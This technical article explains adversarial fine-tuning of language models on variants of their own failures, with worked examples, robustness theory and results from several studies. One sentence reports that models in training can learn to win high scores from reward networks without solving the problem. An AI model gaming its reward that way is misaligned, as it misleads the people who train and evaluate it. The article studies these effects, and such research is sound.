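# Fine-tuning language models on adversarially generated variants of their own failures: does robustness extend beyond the training distribution?

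## How models are trained on variants of their own failures

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. It can solve a problem in one form and fail it in another, even when both forms require the same reasoning. Researchers call a model robust when its answers stay correct under such changes. One way to seek robustness is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, in this case altered versions of problems it got wrong.

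A model that has practised on altered problems will tend to do better on more of the same. Whether it also does better on alterations that nobody thought to include is a separate matter, since it may only have picked up the habits of whatever wrote its practice material. The procedure is a loop:

1. Test the model on problems with known answers.
2. Collect the problems that it fails.
3. Generate *variants* of them, altered versions whose correct answer is also known.
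4. Check the answer to each variant, and relabel the variant if the alteration has changed the answer.
5. Train the model on the variants.
6. Test it again, on new variants and on ordinary, unaltered problems (its *clean accuracy*), and go back to step 2 with whatever it still gets wrong.

The *generator* is whatever produces the variants, which can be a template, a search procedure, a person or another language model. The *perturbation* is the kind of change it makes, such as new numbers, a typing error, a paraphrase or an irrelevant sentence.

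In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) ran this loop once with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's open eight-billion-parameter model. They used a search procedure to find difficult variants of school mathematics problems, tested the model on them, and kept for training only the variants it answered incorrectly, up to 100 per original problem and 10,000 in total. They then trained the model on worked solutions and tested it on variants of problems not used in training.

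In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) created failures instead of finding them. They had the model attempt each of a set of competition mathematics problems four times and kept only the problems it solved every time. Then they corrupted part of a correct solution and had the model continue from there. The advantage of this method is that a wrong answer points to the corrupted text, since the model had solved the problem four times without it.

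### Symbolic templates and four kinds of variant

Symbolic templates are the most orderly way to generate variants. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems, into templates with blanks. Each template lists the variables (names, objects, numbers), the values each can take, the conditions they must meet together, and a formula for the solution. Filling in the blanks produces a new problem, and the formula gives its answer.

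One of these templates concerns a cook who peels N1 items of food a minute and sautés N2 of them in T minutes. How long does she need to peel and sauté TOTAL items? In the version that Mondorf and colleagues print, N1 runs from 4 to 15, N2 from 20 to 50, T from 5 to 20 and TOTAL from 60 to 200, and both N1 and N2 must divide TOTAL without remainder. The answer is

time = TOTAL / N1 + (TOTAL / N2) × T

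A cook peels 10 shrimp a minute and sautés 25 per 15-minute batch, so 200 shrimp take her 200/10 + (200/25) × 15 = 140 minutes. Four variants of this problem follow, each with an easy mistake to make.

| Variant | What changes | Correct answer | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renumbered | She peels 12 a minute, sautés 30 per 10-minute batch and has 180 shrimp | 180/12 + (180/30) × 10 = 75 minutes | 140, the answer to the original |
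| Irrelevant sentence | "Fifty of the shrimp are slightly smaller than the rest." | 140 minutes | 105, after subtracting the fifty |
| Corrupted partial solution | The model must continue from: "Peeling takes 20 minutes. At 20 shrimp a batch, she needs 10 batches." | 140 minutes | 170, from ten batches instead of eight |
| Edit that changes the answer | "She has two such pans and cooks a batch in each at the same time." | 200/10 + (8/2) × 15 = 80 minutes | 140, after ignoring the new sentence |

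Changing the numbers in a problem helps show whether a model computes the answer or recalls it. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues drew 50 test sets from their 100 templates, all with the same reasoning steps, and found that the scores of Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, varied by more than 12 percentage points between sets. In 2026, Mondorf and colleagues found that all seven open models they tested, the largest with about 72 billion parameters, still scored lower on difficult versions of these templates, though those models also date from 2024.

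The irrelevant sentence about small shrimp is based on another technique that Mirzadeh and colleagues used. In their example, a boy picks kiwis over three days, and five of the kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Two models that have since been superseded, o1-mini and Llama3-8B, subtracted those five and gave 185 instead of the correct answer, 190.

A corrupted partial solution adds an error to the working but keeps the question unchanged. Li and colleagues take a correct solution the model generated, cut it off at the start or after a quarter, a half or three quarters of its length, and replace roughly the next tenth of the text with a fluent passage that contains a misleading step. The model has to detect the error and still reach the right answer.

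Training on edits that change the answer, such as the variant with two pans, removes the reward for ignoring whatever looks added. If every added sentence in the training set is irrelevant, a model can score well that way without working out whether the sentence matters. Such a regularity is a *generator marker*, a feature of the generated text that reveals the answer or the trick without any need to solve the problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues also wrote additions that change the answer, in order to raise difficulty. In one of their problems, a 60-minute telephone call costs $31, but $24 once a clause adds a cheaper rate after 25 minutes, and $18 once another adds a discount. An appendix by Mondorf and colleagues describes these added sentences as irrelevant, which the telephone example contradicts.

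### Where the loop goes wrong

Wrong labels are a particular danger because the loop selects for them. When the model gives the true answer to a mislabelled variant, the test counts a failure. Suppose that 2 per cent of variants carry a wrong label and that the model fails 10 per cent of the correctly labelled ones. About 11.8 per cent of all variants then count as failures, and roughly one in six of those is a labelling error. This proportion rises as the model improves.

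Templates reduce the risk but don't remove it. Without the condition about remainders, the generator may produce a question about cooking 190 shrimp in batches of 25. The formula gives 7.6 batches and 114 minutes, but a real cook needs eight batches and 120 minutes. To catch such errors, Mirzadeh and colleagues checked that the original numbers satisfied all the conditions and reproduced the original answer, and they read ten random samples from every template. They also reviewed by hand any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly, since low scores alone don't show whether a question is hard or wrong. Mondorf and colleagues found a subtler fault when they reused EngTrace, a set of engineering templates. In some templates, the value of one variable determined what the problem asked for, such as the greatest load on a rod or the amount by which it stretches. They split these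 templates in two because each covered two different solutions.

When a language model writes free-form variants, there is no formula for computing the correct answers, so a person or another model has to solve each variant independently. If another model does this, it may share the weakness under study.

Near-duplicates make the second test misleading. The ranges and conditions of the peeling template allow about 2,100 combinations of numbers, even without changing the cook's name or the food, and one formula answers all of them. If half of these go into training and half into the test, a high score shows only that the model has learned that formula. Mondorf and colleagues avoided this by dividing their data by template, with 70 per cent for training and 15 per cent each for tuning and testing, so that no template appeared in more than one set. Templates in different sets can still resemble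 each other, since school mathematics problems use a limited range of scenarios.

Some variants are strange rather than hard. The food list in the peeling template includes clams, which nobody peels, but that does no harm. A generator rewarded for every failure is more likely to produce nonsense, because garbled text is an easier way to make a model fail than a clever distraction. Training on garbled text then prepares the model for inputs that few people will ever type. To avoid gibberish, Li and colleagues limit how much of a passage their generator may edit. Eight-digit quantities would similarly make the shrimp problem harder as arithmetic but not as reasoning, so Mirzadeh and colleagues kept their number ranges close to those of GSM8K.

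### Training by imitation and training by reward

In *supervised fine-tuning* the model learns to imitate given answers or worked solutions. For a problem q and a solution with tokens y1, y2 and so on, training adjusts the model to increase the sum of log P(yt | q, y1 … yt−1), the log-probability of each token given the problem and the solution so far. Mondorf and colleagues used the solutions built into the templates. These are correct and readily available, but every variant of a template has the same explanation with different numbers, and training rewards reproducing the wording as much as doing the arithmetic. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) objected to imitation more broadly in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what a model could discover, so they trained one model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero,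 without any worked solutions.

Their alternative was *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a term from *Tulu 3* (2024). The model generates its own attempts at a problem, and an automatic check compares each final answer with the known one. In the simplest form, which *ReSyn* (2026) describes, a correct attempt receives a reward of 1 and any other attempt receives 0. Training makes the rewarded attempts more probable without prescribing how the model should reach the answer. The check replaces the reward model used in earlier methods, a second neural network that scores responses. Guo and colleagues avoided such networks for reasoning tasks because a model in training can learn to get high scores from them without solving the problem.

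The work described here usually uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to turn rewards into changes in the model. For each problem the model writes a group of attempts, 16 in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. GRPO scores attempt i, with reward ri, as Ai = (ri − mean) / standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation of that group's rewards. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with positive scores and lowers it for the rest, within limits on the size of each step. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the score depends entirely on how an attempt compares with others on the same prompt. A group of 16 failures or 16 successes therefore teaches the model almost nothing, because every reward equals the mean and every score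 is 0. Li and colleagues ran into this problem because their model at first almost never recovered from a corrupted solution. RLVR can also use other algorithms. *Tulu 3* used PPO, an older algorithm that trains a separate network to estimate how much reward to expect.

This means variants can be too hard as well as too easy. Supervised fine-tuning has no upper limit on difficulty, because the model is given a worked solution to copy however badly it does on its own.

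RLVR depends on checking answers correctly, but the check can be wrong. Mondorf and colleagues scored their tests by reading the last number in a response. If the correct answer was 140 minutes, a response ending in "2 hours and 20 minutes" would be marked wrong, so their prompt requires a single number in a fixed place. For finance and engineering problems, they accepted anything within about 1 per cent, which would let 141 pass for 140. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats such errors as random noise in the reward. If the check accepts wrong answers at rate ρ0 and rejects correct ones at rate ρ1, a correct attempt receives an average reward of 1 − ρ1 and a wrong one receives ρ0. The difference, which would be 1 with a perfect check, shrinks to 1 − ρ0 − ρ1. With rates of 5 and 15 per cent, it is 0.8.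 A trainer who knows both rates can rescale the reward to restore the difference to 1 on average.

A wrong label misjudges every attempt at the same problem, so its errors are not random in this way. Suppose the variant with the fifty small shrimp is labelled 105 instead of 140. Supervised fine-tuning would teach the model to subtract the fifty. Under GRPO, if every attempt reaches 140, all earn 0 and the label has little effect, but if two attempts subtract the fifty, only those two earn a reward. Wrong labels therefore harm reinforcement learning mainly when they match an error the model already tends to make.

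### Four distances from the training distribution

The training distribution is the range of inputs that the training generator tends to produce. Tests can depart from it to varying degrees, four of which are useful to distinguish.

*Held-out items* are produced by the generator used in training, but from problems the model did not train on. For example, a model trained on renumbered versions of the peeling problem might be tested on a renumbered version of the telephone problem. Mondorf and colleagues divided problems by template, which gives a test at this distance from the training data.

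A *held-out generator* produces the same kind of perturbation as in training, but by a different method. For example, if one program wrote all the irrelevant sentences in training, a person or a different language model writes the ones in the test, phrasing them differently and perhaps putting them in another part of the problem. Reading-comprehension models were already failing this kind of test in 2017.

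A *held-out perturbation* is a kind of alteration that was absent from training, such as typing errors for a model trained only on problems with new numbers. A *held-out task* is further from the training data because it tests a different skill or subject. Li and colleagues trained on mathematics and included a test in which the model has to find and explain the first mistake in a solution to a programming problem.

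This order is rough, since a very unusual generator may be harder to handle than a mild new perturbation. Tests also combine distances. Li and colleagues trained a model on corruptions it had written in competition problems, then tested it on corruptions that GPT-5, an OpenAI model, had written in GSM8K problems, so both the generator and the source of problems changed. They also used RUPBench, a benchmark of questions with edited vocabulary, syntax or meaning. Part of it covers everyday knowledge, so a model trained on mathematics faces a new perturbation and a new subject at once. A good score on such a test covers both changes, but a poor score is harder to interpret because either change could have caused it.

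To compare studies that use different tests, it helps to express the improvement at a distance as a share of the improvement close to home:

retained gain = (score after − score before, on the new test) / (score after − score before, on the training generator's own test)

Suppose that training raises a model's score from 40 to 80 per cent on held-out items and from 50 to 70 per cent on variants from a held-out generator. The retained gain is the second improvement divided by the first, 20/40, or 0.5. A value near 1 means that nearly all of the improvement carried over, a value near 0 means that it was limited to the training generator, and a negative value means that training lowered scores on the held-out generator's variants. This ratio is not an established measure in the field.

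Retained gain needs careful interpretation because two tests seldom offer the same room for improvement. If the model had started at 90 per cent on the new test, it could have gained at most 10 points, and its retained gain could not have exceeded 0.25 even with a perfect score. A low starting score on the new test has the opposite effect and can push the ratio above 1. Differences in difficulty also distort the ratio, since a 10-point gain may come from tidier formatting on easy items but require better reasoning on hard ones. The ratio is also unreliable when the in-distribution gain is small. On a test of 1,000 items with scores near 50 per cent, chance alone moves each score by about 1.6 points, so a 2-point gain in the denominator could be mostly noise.

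## What theory predicts about gains on unseen inputs

Most of the theory of training on altered inputs concerns image classifiers. An attacker changes an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice, but the classifier then assigns the image to the wrong class. *Adversarial training* means training the classifier on such images. Part of the mathematics also applies to text, including the reasons to expect gains on unseen inputs and the cases where there is no reason to expect them.

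### The min-max objective

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, write the aim of adversarial training as follows, crediting a 2017 paper by Madry and colleagues:

minimise over θ: Σi [ max over δ in S of L(f(xi + δ), yi; θ) ]

Here f is the model and θ its parameters, xi is a training input with correct answer yi, and L is the loss, which rises as the model's answer gets worse. S is the set of allowed perturbations. For images, S often contains every perturbation that changes each pixel by at most ε. For text, it might contain every irrelevant sentence of up to twenty words.

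The inner maximisation finds the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation adjusts the model to lower that loss. If the sum ends up near zero, the worst-case loss on every training input is low, and so is the loss for every other perturbation in S. The formula doesn't cover perturbations outside S, so a model that handles every irrelevant sentence perfectly may still fail on typing errors. The formula also covers only the training inputs, so extending the result to new problems requires a further statistical argument.

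For text, no generator is guaranteed to find the true maximum. Even a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 strings of twenty words. Training therefore lowers the loss on whatever the generator finds, which can be a small part of S.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained a classifier on ImageNet photographs altered by a one-step attack. This attack computes once whether to raise or lower each pixel value, then changes every value by the full ε. With ε at 16 on a 0–255 scale, training raised accuracy against the attack from 29.5 to 73.9 per cent. Accuracy rose only from 0.7 to 1.5 per cent against an iterative attack, which stays within the same limit but takes many small steps and recomputes the direction each time. The retained gain, the second increase divided by the first, was about 0.02. Both attacks make the same kind of perturbation,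 so this test held out only the generator. Training on a single one-step attack did protect the classifier against other one-step attacks.

They also found that a classifier trained at one fixed ε became robust only at that ε. This is probably because a one-step attack always moves the pixels by the full amount, so the training set contained no smaller changes. They therefore drew ε at random for each image. A text generator that always inserts exactly one sentence could cause the same problem.

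Adversarial training works better when the search for adversarial inputs is stronger. Kurakin and colleagues gained nothing from training on iterative attacks, but such training has since become a standard baseline on smaller images. Lee and colleagues used ten-step attacks to train a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes. It classified 56.4 per cent of test images correctly under the same type of attack and 51.8 per cent under a stronger attack not used in training. Robustness can therefore extend across most of S when the generator comes close to finding the worst case, at least where S is as simple as a limit on pixel changes.

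A low training loss can also mean that the search for failures has failed. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a classifier of handwritten digits against three kinds of pixel noise, using attacks that followed the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For two of the three kinds, the classifier looked robust only because it had learned to flatten the gradient. Attacks that needed no gradient cut its accuracy to about half. Similarly, when a text generator stops finding failures, the model may still have weaknesses that the generator can't find.

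### A bound on error in a new domain

The min-max objective contains no measure of how far a test lies from the training data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, supplied one for classifiers that answer yes or no. They train a classifier on a source domain, here the output of the training generator, and test it on a target domain, here the new test. With probability at least 1 − c, every classifier in a class H satisfies

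target error ≤ source error + ½D + 4√[(2v log(2m) + log(2/c)) / m] + λ

- *Source error* is how often the classifier is wrong on the training generator's variants.
- *D* is the distance between the domains. Take any two classifiers in H and compare how often they disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. D is twice the largest such gap, so it lies between 0 and 2. Estimating it requires samples from both domains but no labels.
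- *The square root* allows for chance in those samples. The number of inputs sampled from each domain is m, and v is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that classifiers in H can label in every possible combination.
- *λ* is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single classifier in H achieves. If it is high, no classifier does well on both domains, and training on the source alone can't be expected to produce one that does well on the target.

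The bound rarely gives a useful number for a language model, even on yes-or-no questions. Two models might agree except that one reverses its answer whenever it detects the new generator's style. If it detects that style in 95 per cent of the new variants and, mistakenly, in 5 per cent of the old ones, the two models disagree on 95 per cent of the target and 5 per cent of the source. D is then at least 1.8, so the bound on target error is at least 90 per cent even if every other term is zero. Large language models are flexible enough to pick up many such differences, and D reflects them whether or not they are relevant to the answer.

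The square-root term is worse. If v is about as large as the number of parameters, which is 8 billion for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, bringing this term below 1 takes more than 7 trillion sampled inputs from each domain. A limit above 1 is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1 anyway. Estimating λ requires labelled examples from the target domain, and anyone who has enough of those can measure the target error directly.

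The model may still succeed when the upper limit is too high to be useful. But Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that, without labelled target examples, no learning method can guarantee success unless the domains are similar (a small D) and some single classifier does well on both (a small λ). Both conditions are needed even when each input has the same correct answer in both domains.

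In one of their examples, source and target inputs alternate along a line. All source inputs are labeled 0 and all target inputs 1, and each available classifier can only split the line at one point. Packing the points more closely makes the measured distance between source and target arbitrarily small, yet a classifier that is perfect on the source gets almost all of the target wrong. By this result, the fact that arithmetic is the same whoever writes a word problem does not alone guarantee that gains on one set of problems will carry over to another.

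### A toy model of a generator marker

A small calculation shows why a model might learn patterns in its generator's output even when it could solve the task without them. The task is to decide whether a given sentence in a word problem is relevant to the answer, and half of these sentences are. People wrote the ordinary problems. In the variants, a program wrote the sentence in a recognisable style and always placed it before the question if it was relevant and after the question if it was not.

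The model can use two cues. The core cue is what the sentence says about the quantities in the problem, and it gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time everywhere. The sentence's position is a generator marker. It gives the right answer every time on the variants and is no better than a coin toss elsewhere. If a share p of the training data is variants, a model that uses position on generated-looking text and the core cue on everything else scores

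p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.9 = 0.9 + 0.1p

| Rule | Training data | Ordinary problems | Held-out items | Same style, random position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core cue everywhere | 0.9 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Position everywhere | 0.5 + 0.5p | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Position on generated-looking text, core cue elsewhere | 0.9 + 0.1p | 90% | 100% | 50% |

Using position everywhere beats the core cue only when variants make up more than 80 per cent of the training data, and it sharply lowers clean accuracy. Switching between the cues beats the core cue whenever the training data include any variants, and it keeps clean accuracy at 90 per cent. The failure doesn't show up on ordinary problems or held-out items, only when a new generator reproduces the variants' style but not the placement, which is roughly how reading-comprehension models lost their gains in 2017. If the model used the core cue before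 training, its score on that test falls from 90 to 50 while its score on held-out items rises from 90 to 100, a retained gain of −4.

If a new generator's text resembles human writing, the model would not recognise it as generated. The model would then use the core cue and score 90 per cent, a retained gain of 0, so the test would not reveal the fall to chance.

Using more than one generator can change which cue is more accurate. Suppose that a second program writes in the same style but places its sentences at random, and that the original program supplies a share s of the variants. The position cue is then right on s + 0.5(1 − s) = 0.5 + 0.5s of them. This exceeds the core cue's 0.9 only if s is above 0.8, so the core cue is the better rule once the second program writes more than a fifth of the variants. If the second program reversed the placement instead, the core cue would be better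 once that program wrote more than a tenth.

All this assumes the model can't tell the two programs apart. If it can, the best rule is to use position on the original program's text and the core cue on the rest, which scores 0.9 + 0.1ps and still beats the core cue alone. If the second program has a perfect marker of its own, the model can learn both markers and again score 0.9 + 0.1p. Ten generators, each with a recognisable style, may therefore teach ten shortcuts, whereas variety helps when the markers contradict each other in text that looks alike.

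The toy model shows which rule scores best, but training may not find that rule. Tramèr and Boneh trained a classifier on both pixel noise and an attack that rotates or shifts pictures, which leaves black pixels at the edges as an obvious sign of the attack. The classifier could have checked for these pixels and switched between two specialised strategies, for an average accuracy of about 77 per cent. It failed to do so and reached 73 per cent. Tramèr and Boneh thought the gap might point to a limitation of adversarial training.

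### Label leaking

Image classifiers have also learned a marker much like the one in the toy model. Kurakin and colleagues tested the *fast gradient sign method*, a one-step attack that uses the true class of a picture to decide which way to push each pixel:

attacked picture = X + ε × sign(gradient of the loss for X and its true class)

After training on attacked pictures, their classifier got 76.6 per cent of clean pictures right but between 86.2 and 88.7 per cent of attacked ones, depending on ε, so the attack had made the pictures easier to classify. They called this *label leaking* and believed that the attack changes pictures so simply and predictably that a classifier can learn to identify the class from the change.

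The effect vanished when they used an attack that ignores the true class and pushes towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. A classifier trained and tested on that attack scored 77.3 per cent on clean pictures and between 72.0 and 73.4 per cent on attacked ones. The effect also vanished with iterative attacks, presumably because their output is more varied. Leaking is easy to miss when it is rare, as in an older classifier of handwritten digits, where they found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test pictures, far too few to offset the errors that the attack caused.

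Text generators usually have access to the correct answer, because every variant needs a label. A language model asked to add a distracting sentence without changing the answer from 140 may avoid using the number 140 in that sentence. A model trained on enough of these sentences could learn to rule out any number that appears in them. One safeguard is to give the answer only to the program that checks the result, and not to the one that writes the distraction. A model that scores higher on variants than on the original problems may have learned this shortcut, although variants can also be easier for other reasons, such as smaller numbers.

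### Trade-offs between kinds of perturbation

If training protects only against the perturbations in S, broader protection requires adding more kinds to S. But Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some data no classifier can withstand two kinds at once. In their example, each input belongs to class +1 or −1. One strong feature usually equals the class, and many weak features are each slightly correlated with it.

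Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each averaging 0.02 in the direction of the class with a standard deviation of 1. Their sum averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class about 98 per cent of the time. Shifting every weak feature by 0.04 reverses the sum but hardly affects the strong feature, so a classifier that relies on the sum fails. A classifier that relies on the strong feature fails when that feature alone is changed by 2, which flips it, although adding 2 to the sum would make almost no difference. By the proof, every classifier has an error of at least 50 per cent averaged over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

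Roughly the same thing can happen with text. A model that relies on one key phrase withstands light rewording elsewhere but fails when an edit changes that phrase, and a model that combines many weak hints has the opposite problem. But on a word problem, a model could avoid both problems by working out the answer, which the theorem's data don't allow. Tramèr and Boneh note that their data are much simpler than real-world data.

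They also measured the effect on CIFAR-10 by training classifiers against one kind of perturbation and testing them on another. The retained gains below come from their scores.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes to every pixel | Changes with a limited total, often to few pixels | 0% | about 19% | 0.26 |
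| Changes with a limited total | Small changes to every pixel | 0% | 53% | 0.8 |
| Small changes to every pixel | Rotations and shifts | 6% | about 9% | 0.04 |
| Rotations and shifts | Small changes to every pixel | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Training on one of the two kinds of pixel noise gives some protection against the other, though far more in one direction than in the other. Training on noise gives almost no protection against rotation, and training on rotation gives almost none against noise.

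Training on both kinds at once worked much better, but with some loss of accuracy. The combined classifier scored 61.1 per cent when each picture was given whichever of the two kinds of noise was worse for it, compared with the 66.2 per cent possible without a trade-off. For noise and rotation, the corresponding figures were 65.7 and 71.0 per cent. However, accuracy fell from 65.7 to 56.0 per cent when the attacker combined a weaker rotation with weaker noise in the same picture. A model trained on renumbered problems and on problems with irrelevant sentences, but never both together, could likewise do worse on problems that combine the two changes.

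### Hard examples and memorisation

Tramèr and Boneh suspected memorisation when the classifiers they had trained on two kinds of perturbation got every CIFAR-10 training picture right. Lee and colleagues studied memorisation in adversarial training directly. Their hard examples are ordinary pictures that a classifier gets wrong for much of its training, not pictures that a generator has made harder.

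A classifier trained with the 5,000 hardest of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures got up to 100 per cent of them right under adversarial attack, and one trained without them got none right. The zero is partly because these pictures were chosen as ones that classifiers tend to get wrong. But classifiers trained without the 5,000 easiest pictures still got many of those right, so what a classifier learned from the hard pictures seems to have been specific to them.

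Leaving out the hardest 10,000 pictures raised accuracy under attack on the test set from 51.8 to 53.4 per cent but lowered clean accuracy from 87.2 to 84.7. Leaving out the easiest 10,000 lowered accuracy under attack to 49.7 per cent. When the attack was weakened by cutting ε from 8 to 2, dropping the hardest tenth of the pictures no longer helped. An alternative, making the training labels less certain in proportion to a picture's difficulty, raised accuracy under attack to 54.0 per cent and left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

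Their theoretical explanation resembles the toy model. They assume that a hard picture has no feature that is reliable under attack, only weak features and a "memorisation feature" that is reliable in training but not on new pictures. From this they prove that adding hard examples lowers accuracy under attack. The experiments are stronger evidence than the proof, because the proof assumes much of its conclusion.

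All of these models are image classifiers trained on four sets of small images, so the result is only a hypothesis for text. The result is relevant because the loop fills the training set with examples the model finds hard. But unlike a hard image, a difficult variant from a symbolic template still contains everything needed to work out the answer, so a model that fails it has something general to learn from it.

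The training method should also matter. Variants the model fails on every attempt have almost no effect under GRPO, but supervised fine-tuning can still make the model memorise their solutions. If the image result carries over, imitating solutions to the hardest variants should help less on new inputs than imitating solutions to moderately hard ones.

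## Experiments comparing harder variants with easier ones

Mondorf and colleagues sorted variants that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had failed into three sets by difficulty and trained a separate copy of the model on each. The copy trained on the hardest failures scored highest, which goes against the finding for images that the hardest examples are poor training material. But the test stayed very close to the training data, and part of the apparent gain comes from how the researchers chose the test questions.

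### Scoring difficulty from the model's response

The difficulty score depends on what the model writes in reply to a variant. While a language model writes, each layer of its network represents every token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Mondorf and colleagues take the hidden states from layer 21 of 32 and average them over the whole response, which gives one vector H. They do the same for up to 200 correct responses to other variants of the same template and compute the mean μ and covariance Σ of those vectors. The score is

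difficulty = (H − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (H − μ)

They call this the Mahalanobis distance, although that name usually refers to its square root. Unlike ordinary distance, it allows for how much correct responses differ among themselves. Suppose that H had only two numbers, and that correct responses had a standard deviation of 1 on the first and 10 on the second, with no correlation between them. A response that is 5 away from the mean on the first number scores 25. One that is 5 away on the second scores only 0.25, because correct responses often stray that far. (With 200 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, Σ has no exact inverse, so in practice the calculation needs an approximation.)

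To check the score, they generated 1,000 variants from each template and compared the scores of the model's right and wrong answers. On GSM-Symbolic, a wrongly answered variant scored higher than a correctly answered one from the same template about 80 per cent of the time. The figure was 74 per cent on FinChain, a set of templates for financial problems, and 78 per cent on EngTrace. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model finds its own response, did no better than chance. A much simpler score, the number of edits needed to turn a response into the nearest correct one, did almost as well as the hidden-state score, reaching 78 per cent on GSM-Symbolic.

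Scores based only on the problem text reached between 51 and 54 per cent. A difficult variant in this experiment is therefore one on which this model did very badly, and another model might solve it easily.

One template concerns a girl who practises an alphabet by writing it out several times, then part of it once, and then everything again. In a low-scoring variant, she writes the 28-letter Arabic abjad eight times and a quarter of it once, and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, correctly answers 462 letters. In a middling one, she writes the 24-letter Korean hangul nine times and half of it once, and the model sets up the problem correctly but makes an addition error, answering 356 instead of 456. In a high-scoring one, she writes "the alphabet" nine and a half times, and the model uses 26 as the number of times she writes it, answering 1,014 instead of 494. This hardest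 variant, unlike the other two, does not state how many letters the alphabet has, so it also requires the model to recall that fact.

### Searching for difficult variants

Many templates allow too many variants to score them all, since each score requires a full response from the model. Mondorf and colleagues therefore use beam search, which keeps a short list of the most difficult variants so far (the beam) and looks for worse ones nearby:

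1. Take each variant in the beam and replace one blank at a time with the other allowed values. Add some random variants of the template.
2. Score these candidates cheaply, from the problem text alone. For each variant in the beam, keep 16 candidates, roughly 60 per cent of them for their high scores and the rest at random.
3. Have the model answer these candidates, and compute the full difficulty score.
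4. Keep the 16 most difficult variants as the new beam, and repeat for 15 rounds.

In the peeling problem, a single step might change the cook's name from Sophia to Claire or her speed from 10 items a minute to 12. The search covers up to 3,840 variants per template. After six rounds, the median accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the variants in the beam fell to zero.

Random sampling exposes fewer failures than the search does. Compared with its accuracy on the original GSM8K problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy fell by 17.6 per cent on all the variants that the search had explored, but by only 9.7 per cent on an equal number of random variants. For Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, the losses were 9.0 and 2.2 per cent.

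### Training on easy, middle and hard failures

Mondorf and colleagues ranked the 8,694 failed GSM-Symbolic variants by difficulty and split them into three sets of 2,898. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set for 300 steps, using the templates' own worked solutions, the same learning rate and nearly the same other settings. The full test had 990 variants, ten from each of 99 templates. They dropped the hundredth template because the model had failed every variant of it, so any gain there would have meant learning the task for the first time. They also collected test variants that the model had failed before fine-tuning and divided those into thirds by difficulty.

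The table gives accuracy in per cent. All columns but the last concern GSM-Symbolic and the GSM8K problems behind it.

| Training set | Full test | Easiest failures | Middle failures | Hardest failures | 100 original problems | FinChain, full test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 86 | 54.4 |
| Easy failures | 72.9 | 78.2 | 60.2 | 36.8 | 79 | 60.1 |
| Middle failures | 81.1 | 75.9 | 85.7 | 53.4 | 88 | 64.4 |
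| Hard failures | 83.0 | 73.7 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 86 | 64.6 |
| Random sampling | 86.2 | 80.5 | 88.0 | 72.9 | 88 | 69.9 |
| 20% easy, 30% middle, 50% hard | 88.2 | 86.5 | 91.7 | 83.5 | 91 | 72.1 |

On the full test, training on easy failures clearly gave the worst results. The difference between middle and hard failures was 19 variants out of 990, which could be due to chance, and the two sets tied on FinChain. These results give more reason to avoid the easiest failures than to prefer the hardest ones.

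The stronger evidence for training on hard failures comes from the hardest third of failed test variants. The copies trained on easy, middle and hard failures solved 49, 71 and 114 of these 133 variants, and differences that large are not due to chance. Gains also carried over better from hard to easy variants than from easy to hard. The copy trained on hard failures scored 85.7 per cent on the hardest third and 73.7 per cent on the easiest, a retained gain of 0.86 if the hardest third counts as its own test. The copy trained on easy failures had a retained gain of 0.47 in the other direction. The corresponding figures on FinChain were 0.74 and 0.38.

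On each third of the FinChain failures, the copy trained on failures of matching difficulty scored highest of the three. On the easiest third, the copy trained on hard failures scored 46.9 per cent, compared with 68.5 per cent for the copy trained on easy failures. So training on hard variants did not give the full benefit of training on easy ones.

### Why scores on past failures start at zero

The untrained model has three zeros in the first row of the table because Mondorf and colleagues selected for these subsets only variants that it had failed. It would score zero on them however capable it was, and any change to the model can only raise that score.

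Suppose a model solves 700 of 1,000 variants, and training changes which ones it solves but not how many. If the new errors are independent of the old ones, the trained model solves 70 per cent of the 300 old failures, or 210, and fails 30 per cent of the 700 old successes, also 210. Its score on the old failures rises from 0 to 70 per cent, while its overall accuracy stays at 70 per cent. In practice, errors overlap between versions of a model, so the rise would normally be smaller, but it would still look like an improvement.

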